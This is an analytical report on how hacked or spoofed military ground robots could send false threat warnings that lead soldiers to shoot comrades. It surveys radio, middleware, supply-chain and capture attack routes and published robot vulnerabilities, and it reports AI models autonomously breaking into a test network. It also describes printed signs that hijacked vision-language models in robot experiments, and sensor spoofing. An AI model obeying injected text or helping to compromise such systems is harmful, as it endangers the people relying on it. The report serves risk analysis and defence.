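# Hacked military robots and false threat warnings to the soldiers beside them

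## The hacked robot on patrol and the terms needed to discuss it

Armed ground robots are uncrewed vehicles on wheels, tracks or legs that carry a weapon, cameras and other sensors. A person usually drives them by remote control from a safer place. Armies are also testing robots that move with their troops, or ahead of them, and send back what their sensors detect. Soldiers who rely on such a robot learn of some dangers sooner. They also take on a new risk, because an enemy who gains control of the robot's software can influence what the soldiers think is dangerous.

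*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) presents a scenario in which a platoon is patrolling in a foreign country with an armed robot partnered with one of the soldiers. Nobody in the platoon knows that enemy forces have hacked the robot's software. False threat warnings start to arrive, and the robot's partner opens fire and kills another member of the platoon. The scenario takes up three sentences of the paper, which is mainly about legal blame.

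The paper calls the scenario hypothetical and claims little basis for it. For a related scenario about a warship, it cites a real event, a Japanese destroyer's downing of a US Intruder aircraft in 1996. For the robot, it cites only a July 2022 newspaper story about a robot dog with a submachine gun on its back. The gun-carrying robot is real, but the hack and the death are conjecture, so the case for taking the danger seriously has to rest on evidence about its separate parts.

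The soldier and the robot form a human-machine team, in which people and machines pass information and decisions both ways while pursuing a shared task. Armies and scholars define the term in many ways, but Walker-Munro and Assaad find two-way communication in nearly all the definitions and see it as the weak point. They think "supervision" better describes the relationship between a missile drone and an operator watching from another continent. An attacker who hacks a robot that only takes orders can hurt nearby troops with its gun or its bulk. If the robot also sends information back, the attacker can also trick the troops into shooting one another.

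### The path of one warning

The first example is a genuine warning. At dusk, a robot is moving along a hedge 50 metres ahead of its platoon, and a man with a rifle is lying 200 metres to the north-east.

The robot's heat camera records him as a warm patch in an image. Detection software, typically a neural network trained on many labelled pictures, draws a box around the patch and attaches a label and a score, such as "person" and 0.8. A sun-warmed rock can briefly look like a man, so tracking software links the boxes from successive images into a track. A track is the system's running estimate of where one detected object is, how it moves and what it is. With each new image, the software predicts where the object should be, then moves that estimate part of the way toward the new measurement. If it predicts 200 metres, the sensor measures 204, and the measurement has a weight of one quarter,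 the new estimate is 201. After enough consistent updates, the software treats the track as firm.

So far the software has only the man's distance and direction from the robot. To put him on a map, it must also use the robot's own position and heading, and an error in either puts him in the wrong place. If the heading is wrong by five degrees, a man 200 metres away is plotted about 17 metres from where he really is, and an enemy and a comrade can be that close together.

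The robot then sends a threat warning, a message that a hostile person or object is present, usually with a position. The message might contain a label, a map reference, a time and the robot's identity. It may well leave out the image, because radio capacity in the field is scarce. A red symbol appears on the soldier's tablet or eyepiece.

The soldier's decision depends on combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected person or object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Software can help, but friend and enemy look much the same on a heat camera, so the label "hostile" has to be based on other evidence, such as a visible weapon or a record of where the platoon's own people are. The soldier can look through a sight, ask on the radio, take cover or shoot, and may have only a few seconds to choose.

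Each step discards information, so the camera's picture reaches the soldier only as a symbol. This makes the warning fast enough to be useful, but it also means the soldier can't easily tell a correct symbol from a false one.

### Four different failures

Suppose the red symbol appears but no enemy is there. Four things could have gone wrong with the robot, and they need different remedies.

The false warning could be a malfunction with no enemy interference, caused by a dirty lens or a network that mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle. Walker-Munro and Assaad also describe a scenario in which sensor drones misread their data on a convoy, and a pilot relying on that data attacks vehicles that turn out to hold refugees. The timing of such faults doesn't depend on the tactical situation, and enough testing can give a fair idea of how often they occur.

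Or an enemy may have deceived the robot from outside without tampering with it, for example with a decoy that mimics body heat or with false satellite-navigation signals that make the robot miscalculate its position. This is called spoofing, which means presenting false data as if it came from a genuine source or a real object. The robot's software still runs as its makers intended, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong.

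A compromise, as in the 2022 scenario, is an attacker's unauthorised control over some of the robot's software, data or communications. The camera may work perfectly while the attacker changes the label, track or message later in the process. The attacker can also choose when to act, so a compromised robot may give accurate warnings for weeks and then a false one on the night that suits the enemy. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a robot that merely breaks down at random.

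An attacker can compromise an armed robot without gaining the ability to aim and fire its gun, the failure people probably picture first. Designers can put the gun behind a separate computer or a physical switch that an attacker who controls the map display may be unable to get past. In the patrol scenario, the fatal shot comes from a soldier's rifle, not the robot's gun. A false warning from an unarmed robot, or from any other sensor that soldiers act on, could lead to the same death.

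### Armed ground robots in late 2026

Armed ground robots see regular combat in Ukraine. President Zelenskyy set a goal of at least 50,000 ground robots for 2026, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*. Ukraine's ground robots passed 25,000 missions in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Few of these missions involve shooting. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* reports that the overwhelming majority are supply runs and evacuations of wounded soldiers.

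The robots that have fought so far have mostly done so without soldiers beside them. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes how operators using three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed five Russian soldiers near Dobropillya, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* cites Ukrainian army officials who said that one machine-gun robot held a position for 45 days, serviced and rearmed every second day, with no soldier posted beside it. In an attack that Axe (2026) reported in November, in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Russian drones defeated the robots. A robot alone in a trench has no friendly soldiers to mislead and none within its range. Its operator also watches the camera feed, and so does much of the interpreting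 that software does in the path above.

That could change, partly because of enemy jamming. Ukrainian operators depend on Starlink satellite links, which Russia is working with China to block. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that he expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy to get round the problem. Even the best machine vision still fails on churned-up ground, so this may take a while. But a robot that works without its link also has to do more of its own interpreting.

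American trials come closer to the patrol scenario. On 15 October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran four self-driving vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report that one vehicle climbed a hill, spotted a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two more moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target roughly 300 yards away. US European Command had requested the trial to learn whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of its troops. A Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), adds that the trial was partly meant to test early warning, that every detection went to a human operator, and that DARPA planned another test in December to gather soldiers' opinions of the system.

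Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes a statement that the operator at Fort Knox "has to approve any type of engagement". This rule guards against a robot that fires on its own. It protects much less against a false detection, because the operator relies partly on what the robot sends.

Other machines do parts of the companion's job. In a test in Morocco in October, a small US Army robot called FireAnt set out sensors that detect hostile drones. *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the test as a way to make units more aware of threats around them. At Fort Bragg in August, soldiers tried out a human-machine teaming concept with robots that clear obstacles, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*. *Chinese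 military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reported that in June 2024 members of the US Congress were worried enough about China's armed four-legged robots to want a military study of the threat. Tollast thinks four-legged machines are far more likely than humanoid ones to reach the Ukrainian front, but they are not yet common there.

None of these deployments and trials, as reported, puts an armed robot in a patrolling platoon as one soldier's source of warnings. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, write that militaries still control robots mostly by remote. They illustrate a fuller partnership with a fictional vehicle that is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital when a fallen tree blocks its route in a radio dead zone. The vehicle takes a detour that exceeds its orders, and the commander approves it partway through,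 based on a short message. The 2022 scenario is therefore ahead of ordinary practice, though perhaps not by much. Armed robots exist, some robots already send their detections to a human who decides whether to fire, and at least one military command wants robots for early warning.

### The argument in four premises

Stated as an argument, the danger looks like this:

1. An attacker can gain control of some of the robot's software, data or communications.
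2. With that control, the attacker can make the robot send a false warning that looks genuine.
3. A soldier who receives the warning will, at least sometimes, believe it.
4. A soldier who believes it may fire on a friend.

If all four hold, an enemy can cause fratricide (the killing of one's own or allied troops by friendly fire) without firing a shot.

The premises differ in how much they assume. The flaws that researchers have published in commercial robots are relevant to the first. Hepworth and colleagues give a reason to expect someone to look for more, since they list an adversary who sets out to disrupt the team among the differences between military and civilian robotics. The second premise depends on which step of the warning's path the attacker controls, because changing a label requires access to different data than changing a position.

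The third premise is about people. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and a soldier with that bias would be easy to fool. But soldiers may also resist a machine's direction. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans direct the robots than in teams where the machine gives the direction. A warning isn't an order, though it does influence what soldiers do. The fourth premise may be the most demanding, because soldiers who believe a warning will probably just take cover or look harder in most cases. For someone to die, the false warning has to point to a comrade's position, or a nervous soldier has to mistake a comrade for the enemy.

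Since every premise must hold for a death to occur, the chance of a death on a given patrol is the product of four chances, each assuming that the earlier premises hold. With invented chances of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.0025, or one death in 400 patrols. Halving any one of the four halves the total, so defenders can work on whichever is easiest to reduce.

However, the average can hide the risk of many deaths at once. Suppose that all 400 patrols use the same model of robot and that the 0.1 is the chance of the enemy finding a flaw that lets it hack every one of them. The average is still one death, but there is now a 90% chance that nothing happens and a 10% chance of about ten deaths, perhaps in a single night. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several supposedly separate components fail together. The later chances won't stay fixed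 either, because an attacker can pick a time when soldiers are tired and their comrades are out of sight.

Whether defences can stop a hacked robot from misleading soldiers depends largely on how well methods designed for accidental faults work against an enemy. Engineers usually guard against a faulty sensor by adding more sensors and comparing their readings, but a flaw shared by the sensors undermines this method. A compromised robot can also produce what computer scientists call a Byzantine fault, in which a component gives others arbitrary, possibly conflicting, false information. For example, it might send a warning to one soldier and an all-clear to the command post. Security engineers also use attestation, in which a machine gives another device cryptographic evidence of which software it is running. Attestation can expose a robot whose program an attacker has replaced, but it can't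 confirm that a warm shape behind a hedge is a man, or which side he is on.

The remaining defence is the soldier. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a machine as much as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies. Soldiers can rely on it too much or too little. In Walker-Munro and Assaad's warship scenario, the ship's automated system correctly rates an approaching aircraft as harmless, but the captain disagrees, opens fire and hits an allied fighter. Training that only taught soldiers to distrust their robot would risk more deaths of that kind.

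## How an attacker could get into an armed robot

The first premise holds if an enemy can take control of anything that handles a warning on its way to the soldier. That includes the robot's camera software and radio, the soldier's tablet, and the companies that wrote the tablet's programs. These routes differ in how close the attacker must get and how long before the patrol they must start.

### The routes in and the access each one needs

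The most obvious way in is the radio link between the robot and its operator's controller, which is often a tablet. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the data sent over the link, and authentication lets the receiver check who sent it. Without authentication, anyone who can transmit on the link can pose as the operator. The attacker has to be within radio range, which is tens or hundreds of metres for ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, but a robot that also uses a mobile-phone network may be reachable from much further away. Jamming the link blocks communication with the robot but doesn't give the attacker control of it.

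An attacker positioned between the robot and its controller can relay packets and change some of them, as Australian researchers did to a replica of a US Army robot. An attacker can also compromise the controller itself. It is a tablet that draws the red symbol the soldier sees, so an attacker who controls it may not need to hack the robot. Compromising the tablet takes a few minutes alone with it, or a malicious app or file that somebody installs on it.

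An attacker could also get in through the robot's internal network. Many robots run the Robot Operating System (ROS), middleware that carries messages among the robot's other programs. The camera program publishes its images under a name. The detection program subscribes to that name and publishes its boxes under another name for the tracking program to read. In the original ROS, a coordinating program called the master gives each program the addresses of the others without requiring a password. Any program that can reach the master over the network can read the messages or publish its own. This was convenient in laboratories where only colleagues used the network. ROS 2, the successor, has no master and offers authentication and encryption, but the robot's builder has to switch them on.

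To use this route, an attacker needs access to the internal network, through a cable, the robot's Wi-Fi or another component that the attacker already controls. Owners sometimes give this access by accident. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) describes an internet-wide search for open ROS masters that found two of the research team's own robots, a drone and a Baxter, which the team had never meant to put online. The team also took over a robot with its owner's consent, showing that an open master gives outsiders access to the robot's sensors and motors. Alias Robotics' *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records a similar mistake in a commercial product, a MiR mobile robot that exposed its ROS messages on every network connection it had, including poorly secured wireless ones.

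An enemy can attack a robot without going near it by breaking into one of its software suppliers. Robots contain code from many outside projects, and a weakness in any of them can spread to many systems. In *Securing Internet-Critical Software*, rootxharsh and iamnoooob (October 2026) describe how they got into GNU Savannah, which hosts the source code of Bash, a command program found on most Linux computers. Many robots run Linux. The two researchers could have altered Bash's source code, but they reported the problem and helped to fix 26 flaws in the site. An altered Bash would still have had to get past the people who review and package it before it reached any robot. Makers usually sign their updates digitally so that a robot can reject a forged one, but a signature doesn't help if the enemy is inside the company that signs. An attacker using this route has to start months ahead and can't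 be sure where the altered code will end up, but if it does get into a robot's software, it will be in every robot of that model.

Some makers also run a cloud service that registers robots, stores their keys or relays commands. To get in through this service, an attacker needs an internet connection and access to the owner's account, or to any account if the service doesn't check who owns which robot.

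Finally, the enemy can capture a robot. A machine that goes ahead of the troops is easy to lose, and an army that runs as many ground-robot missions as Ukraine does will lose some to the other side. The enemy can then study a captured robot in a laboratory for weeks. The danger is much greater if the secrets inside one robot work on others. They did with Shark's home vacuum cleaners, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). A researcher who goes by tokay0 found that a digital certificate from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought, but in 24 hours he saw about 674,000 machines give the kind of reply linked to the command feature. The maker fixed the flaw from its own servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. An army whose robots stay off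 the internet would have to update them one by one.

### Six flaws in a military robot dog

The best public evidence of security flaws in a robot that soldiers use concerns the Vision 60, a four-legged machine from the US company Ghost Robotics. In 2021 a gun maker, SWORD Defense Systems, exhibited one with a rifle on its back. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists three flaws from October 2025, and INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) lists three more from July 2026.

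Each flaw has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9 or above count as critical. The score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much of the system it exposes. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or what would happen to a soldier standing nearby.

| Flaw | Score | Where the attacker has to be | What the attacker gains |
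|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-41108, no check on who sends commands | 9.2 | Able to reach the robot's Wi-Fi or 4G/LTE link | Control of the robot |
| CVE-2025-41109, open physical ports | 8.7 | At the robot, long enough to plug something in | All data on the internal network |
| CVE-2025-41110, passwords stored in the app | 7.0 | In range of the robot's Wi-Fi | All data, and control of the robot |
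| CVE-2026-12989, missing login | 8.7 | On the robot's internal Wi-Fi | Live video, sensor management, movement, emergency stop |
| CVE-2026-12990, unnoticed second session | 7.7 | On a nearby network while the operator is connected | Live video and partial control |
| CVE-2026-12991, interception | 8.7 | On the local network | Power to alter messages and lock the operator out |

INCIBE's scores for the open ports and the stored passwords look swapped. It codes the open ports as a flaw that involves a built-in password and an attacker on a nearby network, and the stored passwords as one that requires physical access to the machine.

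The first flaw is the most serious on this scale, and *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), a copy of the US government's entry, lists it at 9.8 on an older version of the scale. It is the only one of the six that INCIBE classes as open to attack from a distant network, presumably because of the mobile-phone link. An attacker has to be close to exploit the other five. On a patrol, the attack could come from a man in the next treeline or a small drone overhead carrying a radio, so getting close is easier for an enemy soldier than for a criminal in another country.

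What each flaw exposes matters more for the patrol scenario. INCIBE says the 9.2 flaw and the interception flaw let an attacker drive the robot or stop the operator from driving it. Driving the robot doesn't by itself put a red symbol on anyone's tablet. The other four flaws expose information. An enemy who uses the missing login or the second session can watch the robot's live video, and could learn from it where the platoon's own people are. An attacker would need to know their positions to aim a false warning at one of them.

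The missing login gives an attacker the most control, because it also lets them manage the robot's satellite positioning and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The unnoticed session may be the most useful to a patient enemy, because the real operator stays connected and has no reason to suspect anything.

The six flaws establish the first premise, at least for the versions of the robot that INCIBE names, but they don't demonstrate a forged threat warning. INCIBE reports no case in which researchers planted a false person in the robot's detections or changed a label, and its advisories don't mention threat-detection software. An army that wanted such software might run it on a separate computer strapped to the robot's back, with its own protections or with none.

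INCIBE listed no fix for any of the six flaws when it published them, though Ghost Robotics may have repaired some for its customers without announcing it. No one is known to have used the flaws in an attack, but the evidence is limited. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation in its notes on INCIBE's *Improper Authentication vulnerability in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) and on INCIBE's records of the missing login and the interception flaw. It wrote each note on the day the record appeared, so the notes don't cover any later attacks. CISA also rated the technical impact of the two 2026 flaws as total but that of the 9.2 flaw as only partial, which is hard to reconcile with INCIBE's description of full control.

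### A humanoid robot and a database of flaws

The G1 EDU, a humanoid robot sold by the Chinese company Unitree, had a comparable problem in August 2026. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme found two separate ways to gain complete control of the computer that runs its movement, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). One requires access to a nearby network. The other starts over Bluetooth, from within range of the robot, and combines several of the routes above. The robot accepted a first message from any Bluetooth device nearby. Its later setup steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. The attacker could then use a programming error in the Wi-Fi setup to take control.

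Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the same computer runs the robot's cameras and speakers. That makes the G1 case somewhat closer to the patrol scenario than most of the Vision 60 flaws, because a robot can warn people through its speaker. Laflamme also showed that one hacked G1 could pass the attack to another, which is a concrete example of a common-cause failure. He tried this with only two robots in one room, but a platoon's robots would often be about that close together.

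Unitree handled the repair better than Ghost Robotics appears to have. It added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, which stopped the Bluetooth attack from working as he had demonstrated it. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version of the robot's own software fixed the remaining flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. says Unitree released a new version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it.

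On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the group's first counts, from data up to 16 November. An attacker could use 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, while 8 required someone to touch the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) needed neither a login nor any action by the user. The group had confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. By the group's own analysis, 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

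These are percentages of published flaws, not of robots. Researchers publish flaws in machines that they can afford and may legally take apart, so a cheap robot dog can have a long list of entries while a secret military vehicle has none. A flaw with no recorded fix may have been fixed. The security company VicOne helped to build the database, and researchers from its laboratory organise the Robotic Hacking Village, an event where people practise attacking robots. A security company has some interest in robots looking insecure, but the raw entries are public and anyone can recount them.

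Even with those reservations, the database suggests that the Vision 60's weaknesses are typical. Robot makers seem to leave out basic checks on who is sending a message, and that is easier to exploit than an obscure coding error.

### The objection that military robots are different

A competent army would probably modify a commercial robot before using it in combat. It could replace Wi-Fi with an encrypted military radio, disconnect the robot from the maker's cloud and the internet, and put its physical ports behind a locked cover. INCIBE does not identify which customers run the versions it lists, and nobody has published a similar examination of a robot configured by an army.

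This objection is a good reason not to read too much into the Vision 60 advisories. Turning off the Wi-Fi would remove most of the July flaws, and a robot without a cloud account can't have its key exposed through one. But isolation protects less against a supplier's compromised code, which arrives with the robot, or against an enemy who has captured the robot. It can also slow down repairs. The official record on other weapons gives reasons to doubt that isolation would hold in practice.

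The best-known evidence comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office. It reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Pentagon teams tried to hack weapons under development as an enemy would. The teams routinely found flaws that could have made a weapon fail its mission. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some programmes had installed commercial software and never changed the default password. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found in its system.

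Two of the tests are closer to the patrol scenario than anything published about robots. In one, the team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw, and could manipulate the system. In the other, the team put a false message on the screens of a weapon system's users as a joke, telling them to insert two quarters to keep operating.

Programme officials told the auditors that they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. They may have been right about particular tests. The auditors did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any ground robots. The tests are also at least nine years old. A 2021 follow-up by the same office found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance, but that three of the five weapon contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when they were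 signed, which gave the contractors little reason to build in protections.

A robot's warning would travel over a network like the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, which is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In a September 2025 memo, which Reuters reported on that October, the Army's chief technology officer called an early version "very high risk". The Army could not control which users saw which data or track what they did, and it could not verify that the software was secure. An intruder in such a network might be able to move from one unit's data to another's without anyone noticing.

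Anduril, which leads the project, said the memo was an outdated snapshot. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process that had helped find and reduce the weaknesses. That is plausible, since prototype reviews are meant to find problems. The memo is therefore weak evidence about the system soldiers will eventually use, but it is better evidence against assuming that new military networks are isolated and hardened from the start, because this one reached the prototype stage without basic access controls.

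The official findings make the objection much less reassuring, but they don't refute it for any particular robot. The first premise is well supported for commercial machines that armies buy. For a purpose-built military robot, it is an inference from other weapons, and a careful programme could make it false for years at a time.

### What AI does to the cost of finding flaws

How long a robot stays secure depends partly on how hard it is to find the next flaw. Robots used to have some protection because an attacker had to understand radio protocols, small built-in computers and middleware, and few people understand all three. The security company IOActive (2026) published an account by a researcher who now thinks this barrier is gone. In tests with the robot-security firm Alias Robotics, an AI agent examined consumer robots given only each product's name and access to the machine, with no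 documentation or earlier research.

AI can greatly reduce the time needed to find software flaws. The security firm Forescout used an AI system to examine ten widely used TCP/IP stacks, the software that devices use to send and receive network data. The system found 99 flaws in 90 hours, Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. Forescout estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without AI. Robots contain this kind of software, and much of it comes from outside suppliers.

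Newer models are also better at turning flaws into attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help, although AISI had not planted any route for them to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed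 every time. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Besides trying known tricks, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

The test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company network is also a very different target from a robot in a field. It stays connected all day and has many computers and user accounts, any of which might offer a way further in. A robot on patrol may be in radio contact for only minutes at a time, runs unusual software, and can be reached only within range of the attacker's transmitter.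 An AI that needs 15 hours of steady access would not get it during a patrol.

An enemy could search for flaws beforehand, though, using a captured robot or one of the same model bought through a third party. The search can run in a laboratory for as long as it takes, and the attack in the field then needs only the result. Cheap AI probably changes the risk most at this stage, because it reduces the number of skilled people needed to study a captured robot, although it doesn't bring the attacker any closer to the robot in the field. That reduction matters less to a major power, which already has such people, than to a militia that captures a single robot and might not have them.

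Safeguards on public models should stop some of these attackers, but they can't be enforced on models that anyone can download. In 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. AISI cautions that the smaller gap doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability.

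AI also threatens protections that a hardened robot would depend on. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries posing a "significant threat" to encryption systems. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any military radio uses them. In the same week, Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for the kind of security chip that can support attestation.

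The Caliptra developers have already patched that flaw. A robot's maker can run the same searches as the enemy, but earlier and with the source code. However, a flaw stays useful to the enemy until somebody installs the repair on the robot, and about half of the robot flaws in the new database have no confirmed repair.

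## How a compromised robot could produce a believable false warning

An attacker who has broken into a robot still has to make its false warning plausible to a soldier. If the robot marked an enemy in the middle of a lake on the platoon's map, for example, the soldiers would only conclude that the robot had a problem.

False information can enter a warning at five places: the scene in front of the robot, the sensor's reading of that scene, the detection model, the track and its label, and the message or display. Tampering at a later stage is usually easier, because changing "friendly" to "hostile" in a message takes far less skill than making a camera register a man who isn't there. But it leaves more true evidence. If the attacker changes only what the soldier's tablet displays, the robot's images will still show no one there, and anyone who checks them can see that something is wrong. Fooling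 the sensor makes every later step work from the same false reading, so the robot's records will support the warning.

Spoofing can falsify the scene or the sensor's reading, but changing a track or a message usually requires a compromise.

### Objects and signs in the robot's view

The easiest way to deceive the robot is to place a decoy in front of it. The attacker has to control only the decoy, but a soldier who sees it clearly may recognise it as a decoy.

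A subtler method uses an adversarial pattern, a design intended to make a detection model give a wrong answer. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes a model turtle, made by four people at MIT, that vision software classified as a rifle from every angle. Hava Siegelmann, who ran a DARPA programme on such attacks, told the magazine they could be devastating in war because people can't identify them. Although people can't see that the pattern will fool the software, a soldier who looks at the turtle can still tell that it isn't a rifle.

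Most of the newer physical tests use patterns to hide people from a detection model, not to make it report people who aren't there. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car. The model detected him reliably when he held a blank sheet of paper, but failed completely when he had a printed pattern on his chest. Volunteers who wore printed patterns in front of surveillance cameras also went undetected in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026). Such patterns could let an enemy approach a platoon unreported, but they can't produce a false warning.

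Distance also limits printed patterns. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 of them from 3, 6 and 9 metres away. They worked under varied light and angles, although two existing defences removed their effect. At 200 metres, a sheet of paper fills only a pixel or two on many cameras, and a heat camera would barely detect the ink.

Words can be more effective than patterns if the robot uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Such a model may treat writing on a sign as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed printed signs in front of a small robot car. Another vehicle blocked the car's path, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to drive on in about 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside the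 path. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the vehicle and 42% with one beside the path. GPT-4o sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the car might crash, then followed the sign anyway.

Another of the team's tests is closer to a false warning. A drone's software was searching for a missing police car, and the attacker put an image of text on a decoy car. GPT-4o accepted the decoy as the police car in 91% of pictures that the team had not used to design the attack. If a label can make a robot mistake an ordinary car for a police car, it might also make a robot mistake a friendly vehicle for a hostile one.

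Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such signs. However, Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool on new pictures than the other model because it reads text better, so newer models could also be easier to fool. A soldier can read the sign too if it is in a language the soldier knows, but the attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish.

### False sensor readings

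To falsify a reading, an attacker has to control either the signal that reaches the sensor or the sensor's software. The scene doesn't change, so a soldier's view and the robot's other sensors can still contradict the false reading.

Much of the research concerns lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections, so another laser can imitate a reflection and add a false point to the picture. The earliest attacks replayed a lidar's pulses from another location, according to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), and later ones could put false points very close to the vehicle. For years, researchers tested these attacks only in laboratories or car parks, with the attacker no more than 15 metres away and the target stationary or moving at walking speed.

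*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a private road with a laser that tracked its target from 110 metres. The laser hid a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h, with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. It also made a self-driving vehicle travelling at 15 km/h stop for a wall that didn't exist.

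The false wall worked only on an older type of lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats this way of adding false objects but not the team's methods for hiding real ones. A wall is also a much simpler shape than a man with a rifle. An enemy with a laser and a clear line of sight could probably confuse a patrol robot, but the tests don't show that he could make it report a convincing gunman.

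The robot's camera would still show an empty field, so a careful attacker would want to fool both sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false camera and lidar data into 400 recorded street scenes. The detection model accepted 166 of 200 invented pedestrians (83%) and 176 of 200 invented cars (88%). This attack was simulated; with real equipment, an attacker would have to aim two devices at once, estimate how the camera and lidar are aligned, and make both false signals arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other.

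An attacker inside the robot's network could skip most of that work. The robot stores its own alignment data, and the attacker could write both false readings directly into its messages. The simulation is therefore a fairly realistic test of what a compromised robot could do, though not of an attack with roadside lasers.

In the experiment closest to the patrol scenario, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*) planted malware in a lidar with technical help from its maker, Ouster. The malware stayed dormant until someone sent it a coded light signal, which worked from as far as 300 feet (about 90 metres). The malware could then add person-like objects to the lidar's data or remove real ones.

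In one recording, a detection model labelled the invented figure as a person in every frame where the figure was walking. In a second, longer recording, it did so in 6,148 of 8,006 frames, or 77%. That would probably be enough to keep a steady symbol on a map, because tracking software can maintain a track through a few missed frames. The invented figures scored 0.35 and 0.37 on average, while the median score for real people in the same recordings was 0.21. A threshold high enough to reject most detections of the invented figures would therefore have rejected more than half of those of real people.

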